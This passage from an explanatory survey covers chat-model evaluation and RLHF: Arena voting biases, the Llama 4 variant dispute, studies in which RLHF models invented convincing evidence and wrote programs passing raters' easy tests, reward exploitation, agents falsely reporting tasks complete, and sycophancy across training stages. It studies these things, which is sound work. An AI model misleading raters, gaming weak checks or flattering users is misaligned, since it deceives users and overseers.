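Like AlpacaEval's length correction, the regression can remove the effect of real quality along with that of style. LMSYS cites step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

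The organisers later also controlled for emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

### Why the ranking can't compare SFT with RLHF

Each entry on the leaderboard combines a base model, its data and several stages of training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a typical case. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, then applied light SFT, reinforcement learning and light DPO. It also dropped more than half of its SFT data as too easy. If Maverick outranks another company's model, any of these choices could be the reason.

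Arena could run a much better test by comparing the published SFT and DPO stages of Olmo 3. Both would qualify in principle, since Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows any model with openly available weights. Each would need many votes, because with 1,000, the minimum for a listing, a gap of less than about 30 points (a win rate of 54%) could be due to chance.

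Even then, a developer may have trained on votes or prompts similar to those in the test. Arena publishes some of its data and shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. An earlier version of its policy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, offered to share up to 20% of the votes with these developers. A reward model trained on such votes would learn the preferences of the people who later judge the chat model, much as InstructGPT's reward model learned from its labellers.

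SFT can also fit a model to this kind of test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on three data mixtures, for the same number of steps each. GPT-4o then compared each resulting model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
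| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without preference training or any gain in exam knowledge. A high score on this kind of test is therefore not evidence that a model had RLHF. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the prompts and how much from more appealing example answers. It also used an automatic judge, so the gain with human voters could be smaller.

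Familiarity with the prompts could help on the live site too, because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

### How much accuracy is worth to voters

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated what voters valued from 115,396 English-language votes. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and involve 105 models. The analysis extends style control by adding a measure of accuracy and letting tastes differ between users. In simplified form, the value of an answer to user *i* is

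$$V_i = \delta_m + \sum_k \beta_{ik}\,x_k - w_i\,L(s)$$

where δ_m is the general appeal of model *m*, the *x* terms are 13 features such as length and tables, and *L*(*s*) is the loss from an accuracy score *s* below 10. The weight *w* is how much the user cares about accuracy. The chance of preferring A to B is again σ(V_A − V_B), if the user doesn't reject both. The estimates also allow tastes to vary with the prompt.

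Another language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy. Its instructions gave 10 to an answer whose checkable claims were all correct, 6 or 7 to one with a minor error or an unsupported claim, and 0 or 1 to one that was fundamentally wrong or made up. For two answers of the same style from the same model, the estimates imply these results for an average user:

| Score of the less accurate answer | How often the perfect answer wins |
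|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Accuracy had the largest effect of anything measured, mainly because voters reject bad answers. Differences in accuracy near the top of the scale mattered much less. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, more often than an answer with perfect accuracy beat one scored 7. Together, the two estimates imply that an answer scored 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were one standard deviation longer.

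Voters may have missed the minor errors or thought them unimportant, and the votes don't show which. Accuracy mattered even less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. On those prompts, a perfect answer beat one scored 7 only 54% of the time.

Errors in GLM 5.2's accuracy scores probably make accuracy look less important to voters than it was. If the errors are random, some answers that GLM scored differently were equally accurate, so accuracy gave voters no reason to prefer the one with the higher score. To check the scores, Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample. The two models agreed on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high 81% of the time, but Claude gave a middling rating to only 46% of the answers that GLM had rated middling. The two models could also agree and both be wrong. For creative prompts with nothing to fact-check,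 GLM's accuracy score instead measured internal consistency and whether the answer followed the instructions.

Once the analysis accounted for accuracy and formatting, a positive tone raised an answer's chance of winning only to about 51%. This suggests that much of the advantage cheerful answers had in Arena's raw figures came from their other features, although the two analyses classified tone differently.

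### Users want different things

An answer with a table won 54% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without one, yet an estimated 42% of users preferred the answer without it. In the units of the formula, a table's effect averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.78 between users. If the effect follows a bell curve across users, the share who prefer no table is Φ(−0.16/0.78), or 42%, where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. Similarly, an estimated 46% disliked emoji, but only 9% preferred shorter answers.

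These differences create a problem for preference training that uses one reward model for everyone. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would score answers slightly higher for including a table. All else equal, with the KL penalty's β set to 0.1, RLHF would then raise the share of answers with a table from about 6% in the data to 24%. The average voter would be a little happier, but the large minority who dislike tables would see four times as many.

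Some users may not care about accuracy either. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% give it no weight. Their main analysis assumes that no user prefers inaccurate answers. An analysis without that assumption fits the data equally well, with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccurate answers.

The researchers simulated 1,000 users with the estimated preferences and compared answers from ten models to see how much a choice of model could depend on taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users would have been better off with one of the others. In 65% of cases, choosing the best of the ten answers for each user and prompt would beat always using Gemini. The chosen models averaged 63 on an index of tests with known answers, compared with Gemini's 70.

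A prompt could achieve much the same. When the researchers told Gemini what a simulated user liked, its answers were predicted to beat its ordinary ones in 68% of comparisons. This large gain required no training, but 42% of it came from links, which raise an answer's predicted win rate whether or not they work.

Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes to test these predictions. They also did not follow individual voters over time, so some of the apparent differences between people may come from the same person wanting different things at different times. Arena's users choose to take part and may not share the tastes of people who use chat models at work.

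### The Llama 4 variant

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement gave Maverick an Arena rating of 1417. The rating came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which was not the version that people could download. Three days later, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the statement.

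LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The variant was also among the models that dropped when Arena controlled for style and tone. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental".

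The public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two versions presumably shared a base model, so the gap shows how far the last stages of training can move a rating. But Meta didn't explain in its announcement how their training differed, so it's unclear whether SFT or preference training caused the gap.

### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. Even if the variants were equally good, the highest of several noisy ratings would usually be too high.

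The size of this effect is disputed. The paper gives two figures for the gain in its own simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

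A rough calculation supports the organisers if the variants are identical. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings will on average be about 14 points too high, which corresponds to a win rate of only 52%. If the variants really differ, choosing the best one can raise the rating much more, and the gain will last.

Singh and colleagues tested both cases with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that this difference is well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena's view is that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable if the version voters prefer is also the most useful, but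 the Llama 4 variant is a reason to doubt that it always is.

The argument about data is partly about how to group the models. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. They estimate that the two groups received 29.7% and 8.9% of the data, which add up to nearly LMArena's figure. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may test private variants. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private variants in the months they checked.

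Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposed releasing all the data to everyone. This would make access fairer, but it would also help every developer train models specifically to score well on the Arena.

Arena has since changed some of its rules but still allows private testing. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that offers early public access through Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

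### What Arena measures besides votes

Pairwise votes suit short conversations better than long tasks in which a model uses tools. For these longer tasks, Arena has a separate ranking, Agent Arena, based on records of people using agents for work such as programming and financial analysis. Arena estimates the causal effect of each choice of component in an agent, such as the model, on outcomes that include task success, users' comments, recovery from tool errors and invented tool results. In August 2026 it added the cost of completing a task to these outcomes.

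Arena's *Product Changelog* records another addition in October 2026, the Arena Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively present a task as complete. Arena has also published scores for its text and search rankings that include a signal for factuality. These measures could catch false claims and unfinished tasks that voters can easily miss.

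AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, is based much more closely on the votes. It rates a new model before enough people have voted on it, using reward models built from millions of users' preferences. RLHF optimises against the same kind of reward model. A developer who trains with a similar one could therefore get a high AutoEval score by exploiting errors it shares with Arena's, and could keep that score until human votes correct it.

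## Raters who approve of wrong answers

Arena's votes can't show whether voters missed a minor error or forgave it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking raters only whether an answer was correct. Raters approved more of a model's answers after RLHF, although hardly any more of them were correct. A later review found serious flaws in part of the training, so the size of the effect is in doubt. But other studies also find that people can approve of inaccurate answers, or rate a more accurate assistant below a less accurate one.

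### Approval before and after RLHF

The study compares SFT models with the same models after PPO, on two tasks with known answers. For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and a model based on Llama 2 7B had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used difficult problems from the APPS benchmark and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

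The raters were more carefully chosen than those who produce much preference data. The researchers hired 45 people for question answering and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping those who were often wrong or simply agreed with the model. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. All the raters earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

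One version of the question-answering model was trained with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
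| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The error rates show how little approval came to depend on correctness. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that raters approve and *f* the share of wrong ones. About half of the answers to the two-option questions were correct, so the error rate *E* is roughly

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s - f = 1 - 2E$$

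With the Arena reward, raters approved correct answers about 18 points more often than wrong ones before RLHF, but only 4 points more often afterwards. With the other reward, they approved correct answers 14 points more often before RLHF and wrong answers 17 points more often afterwards. In programming, approvals and raters' errors both rose by about 14 points. If the programs' correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because approving more correct ones would have reduced the raters' errors.

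The RLHF model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself. Its wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the SFT model's passed 58.3%, but only the RLHF program passed every test the rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why they approved wrong ones.

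The rates at which raters approved wrong answers come from about 100 questions per comparison, so each increase is uncertain by roughly 13 percentage points either way. The programming result also depends on only ten raters, and the rise in their errors is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

### Whether the reward could recognise a right answer

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters much less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

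In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for question answering never received the passage, while the chat model received only its beginning. GPT-4o classified this excerpt as too short to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The chat model usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little besides persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

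They then repeated the Arena-reward version with full passages, a newer Llama model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from the full passages.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so raters might still find the remaining wrong answers persuasive. If raters approved 70% of them, as in the original study, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved, since 28% of answers were wrong. The figure for the original SFT model was about 22%. RLHF can therefore make each wrong answer more convincing without increasing the total number raters accept, if it also makes the model right more often.

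Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either. That is true of much rating work, but they don't mention the shortened passages in their paper, and they describe the training as standard. The question-answering results are better evidence of what happens when the reward can't detect errors than of what RLHF usually does.

The programming reward came from passing the two easiest tests, not from human judgements. The researchers chose these tests because raters in a trial had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This is closer to RLVR with a weak checker than to RLHF, but it is still a useful warning, since programs trained to pass easy tests also fooled people who relied on easy tests. Chandna and colleagues add that limiting the model's output to 384 tokens may have encouraged dense code that was hard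 to read.

Better-equipped raters would almost certainly make fewer mistakes on QuALITY, because its correct answers are the ones chosen by groups of three to five people with no time limit. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed. But more time alone may not be enough. One of the reward models was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit but could not see the whole passage, and the chat model trained with it still learned to mislead.

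### Confident wording

Even with short answers and access to a search engine, people miss many errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

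| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if all their marks were correct, crowd workers caught at most about 9% of the faulty answers in the authoritative group, compared with up to 57% in the cautious group. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each group, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. In the authoritative group, crowd workers marked 2.2% of answers as faulty and the researchers marked 24.6%. That gap is too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and may have been stricter.

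The instructions told crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they had little time to do so. They received £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies that this worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

A separate group of raters gave each answer an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score most, while factual errors counted for much less. The correlation between assertiveness and the overall score was 0.68, so a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour confident answers. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They rightly call this finding preliminary, since the models had different developers and Command had also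 been trained on preference scores.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied another way approval can mislead. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing only its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement and to stay respectful. Another had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

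| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Took both sides of the same personal conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective persona did much better than the others, although its exam scores showed no greater knowledge. Some of its lead may come from firmness, since a model that never changed its answer would also do well. A test in which the user was sometimes right would show whether the persona could tell good objections from bad ones.

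In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one persona. After adjustments, they rated the objective persona lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. All three differences were statistically significant. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default, though with about 50 people per persona the study could have missed a small difference.

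Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval on matters of opinion, so participants weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones, and they had little chance to benefit from the objective persona's accuracy. The prompts changed the personas' tone as well as how often they agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed more than the disagreement itself. A warmer version might have scored as well as the default.

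In the second study, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from one persona and revised their drafts. An automatic grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the results from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. After adjustments, the objective persona's users scored 0.03 points higher than the default's, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. Sycophantic feedback did no measurable harm here, but a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task to show a difference.

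The personas shared one trained model, so the experiment tests user approval as a measure of quality. It doesn't test RLHF, and it can't show which stage of training made the default so agreeable. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, RLHF would favour the default's manner over the objective persona's, but there would be little incentive to make the model more sycophantic than the default.

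### Expert raters and more time

Careful judgement is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a correct judgement of a program, while raters in *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 test of chat models, earned about $0.38 per answer. Judging four answers to each of the 33,207 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $50,000 at the lower rate and up to $1.2 million at the higher one. Most of those prompts needed less expertise than a programming problem, so a developer could save money by using experts only where errors are hard to see.

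Using several ordinary raters per answer is cheaper, but it can make the problem worse. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters approved 41% of the wrong answers from one of the SFT models, and 65% after RLHF. If each rater erred independently at those rates, a majority of three would approve about 37% of wrong answers before RLHF and 72% after. For the same reason, agreement between raters, such as the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers, isn't evidence that they are right.

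Researchers can use experts' verdicts on a small sample of answers to correct ordinary raters' approval rates, just as they can use human votes to correct an automatic judge's win rates. The sample needs to include answers from both the SFT and the RLHF model, because raters may miss errors in one model's answers much more often than in the other's.

Changing the raters' instructions takes little effort. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed errors more closely when raters had first checked for specific errors. These checks cannot help with errors that raters still miss.

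### Separate ratings for separate qualities

In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues replaced the usual choice between two answers with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. GPT-4 did best overall, but an early Claude model scored highest for understandability and harmlessness. A single preference score would have hidden that difference. The ratings also show how far a model is from full marks, which a win rate doesn't show.

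None of the five ratings covers factual accuracy, however, and raters' pay was based on about one answer a minute, or 12 seconds per rating. Adding an accuracy rating would help only if raters had time to check facts. The two groups of human raters and two model judges also differed considerably, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.72 between pairs on individual answers. They disagreed most about conciseness and understandability.

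Like GPT-4o in the SOS-Bench study, human raters struggle to rate the qualities separately. Hosking and colleagues showed some raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less factual, yet raters marked more factual errors in it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness are strongly related. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, ratings of response quality and task effectiveness had a correlation of 0.79, so about 63% of the variation in one could be predicted from the other. Some correlation is expected, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. But a factuality rating that partly measures fluency will favour a fluent wrong answer.

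Even accurate ratings of separate qualities don't determine how much each quality should count. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found that users rated one OpenAI model best on most qualities but were about as willing to continue talking to another. A developer comparing SFT with RLHF could avoid choosing weights by reporting each rating separately.

### Measuring what users achieve

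Users' satisfaction is a weak guide to whether an assistant helped them finish a task. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations in which an assistant guided people through recipes and DIY jobs. Of the features studied, progress through the task correlated most strongly with users' ratings, but the correlation was only 0.26. Outside raters who read the transcripts agreed well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24), so using trained raters instead of users would have measured something different.

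Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured users' decisions directly. Their 1,500 participants faced problems such as investing money or estimating a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, with an ordinary one or with one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

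A test of agreement alone would have scored the ordinary chatbot poorly and would not have shown that it helped. The more sycophantic version did less to bring people together, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain found no such effect, but neither study supports the idea that people always prefer more flattery.

Outcomes are hard to measure because the effects are small. A study would need about 1,100 people per model, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between an SFT model and its RLHF version. It would need fewer people if each made several decisions, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Many outcomes also take months to appear.

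*RLHS* (2025) offers a less demanding compromise, in which raters judge advice after seeing a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. In simulated consultations and experiments with people, models trained on these delayed judgements were more useful than models trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high. The approach depends on the simulation predicting the consequences correctly, which is harder when one decision leads to many others.

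## Sycophancy measured after each stage of training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and researchers commonly blame preference training for it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn that preference and RLHF will make the chat model more agreeable. Measurements after each stage of training only partly support this explanation. Much of the sycophancy is already present after SFT, and the same preference training can increase sycophancy on one benchmark while reducing it on another.

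### The case against preference training

In the best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants from three companies and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. All five had learned from human feedback, but they were finished products, so these results don't show which stage of training caused the sycophancy.

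The researchers therefore examined the preferences themselves. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. In 45% of cases involving the hardest of a set of common misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to one that explained the error.

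Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their preferences during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. Their claim is therefore weaker than the common view.

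### Scores after each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the common view on three models whose developers had released a version after each stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers maths and medical questions and is then given arguments against its correct answers. The score is how often it switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% means the model sides with the user as often as against them. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting doubtful premises, mostly in response to requests for personal advice.

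| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
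| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only +0.3 points. Before preference training, every SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as it did afterward. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

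The 92% figure overstates SFT's contribution because it includes sycophancy the base model already showed. On opinions, Tülu 3's base model already had 78% of the DPO version's score. SFT then added 12.7 points and DPO another 7.2, so DPO accounted for over a third of the rise.

The largest increase after SFT occurred during OLMo 3's RLVR stage, when the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. The study does not count this stage as preference training, but the stage also included general chat scored by a language model, so some of the rise may be due to AI feedback.

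### Opposite verdicts on Tülu 3

Tülu 3 shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. These are some of its scores before and after DPO:

| What the model does | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user's opinion | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Sides with the user's opinion on philosophy | 77.2% | 90.4% |
| Gives up a correct answer for a wrong one | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Gives up a wrong answer for the correct one | 70.0% | 78.5% |
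| Validates the feelings of people asking for advice | 64.9% | 61.2% |
| Avoids direct guidance when the user was in the wrong | 67.2% | 82.8% |

Researchers would conclude that DPO made Tülu 3 more sycophantic if they used only the opinion test, and less sycophantic if they used only SycEval. Both conclusions would be correct, because the tests measure different behaviour. The opinion questions have no agreed answer, so siding with the user doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. On SycEval, DPO made the model less likely to abandon correct answers and more likely to abandon wrong ones, which suggests that it got better at telling good objections from bad ones. Most of the improvement in correcting wrong answers came from maths, where the correction rate rose from 43.3% to 73.5%.

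Even the count of four in nine depends on which scores are averaged. The ELEPHANT figure is an average of four of the benchmark's seven scores for open-ended answers, and it excludes the score in the last row of the table. An average of all seven would rise by about 1.5 points for Tülu 3 at the DPO stage instead of falling by 0.8, and the count would become five in nine. The four-score average already includes avoiding direct guidance on another set of questions, so the reasonable objection that this habit is often tact and not sycophancy applies to both averages.

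### The wording of the objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoided automatic judges by reading the model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions. They separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a user's suggestion moves it. If *a* is the model's own answer and *x* is the wrong answer in a suggestion *s*, then

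$$\mathrm{push} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%. The first term, the right answer's lead, is then 1.1, so a push of 2 makes the wrong answer the more likely one. If later training changes the probabilities to 96% and 1%, the lead is 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model now seems less sycophantic, although the user's claim influences it just as much.

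In all five model families that Yao and colleagues tested, the base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and every version with SFT or later training abandoned its answers more often. Among the Tülu 3 versions, the SFT model did this most often, and DPO made it less frequent. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from OLMo 3's developers, it became more frequent at each stage.

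This seems to conflict with the base models' high SycEval scores, but SycEval's objections were different. They always name a wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and half of them come before the question. They are therefore much like the claims in prompts that base models already followed.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how much naming an answer matters. They used 1,000 exam questions that all their models had answered correctly, and tested two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. The table gives the share of answers that the models changed.

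| Model and type of objection | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% |

When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3's SFT version already gave in almost every time, which left little room for DPO to increase the rate. The rate rose sharply after DPO only when the user objected without naming an alternative. SycEval includes no objections of this kind, so it may have understated how much DPO increased sycophancy in OLMo 3.

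### The models that wrote the preference pairs

Blank and colleagues also ran a nearly matched comparison, giving OLMo 3's SFT model more SFT on the preferred answers from its DPO data. The resulting model gave in to 21.3% of objections that offered no alternative, compared with 31.6% after DPO on the same prompts. DPO also used the rejected answers, which turned out to be important.

When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. The increase in sycophancy seems to come instead from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO trains a student towards whatever distinguishes the model behind the preferred answers from the model behind the rejected ones,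 including tendencies too slight to notice in any single answer.

After training on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 gave in 38.1% of the time, far more often than either model that had written them. Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect when DPO taught a model to use many more headings than any of its examples. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers for OLMo 3, it gave in only 0.6% of the time, but it also became much worse at answering exam questions. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

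Tülu 3's developers had instead used a language model to choose between answers from a large pool of models, and DPO on that data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO on the same prompts raised the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0%. Both cases used the same starting model and training method. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy or more than double it, depending on which models wrote the answers being compared.

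Two models with equal average scores may give in to users on quite different questions, so an average can also hide what preference training changes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 30 models through training, using questions about whether an action was morally wrong. Most already gave in before SFT, and later training raised the average in some cases and lowered it in others. But which questions a model gave in on depended mainly on its later training. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing where the DPO version gave in removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting where the final model would. Knowing where another model trained from the same base gave in removed only 19%.

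### Whose preferences the studies tested

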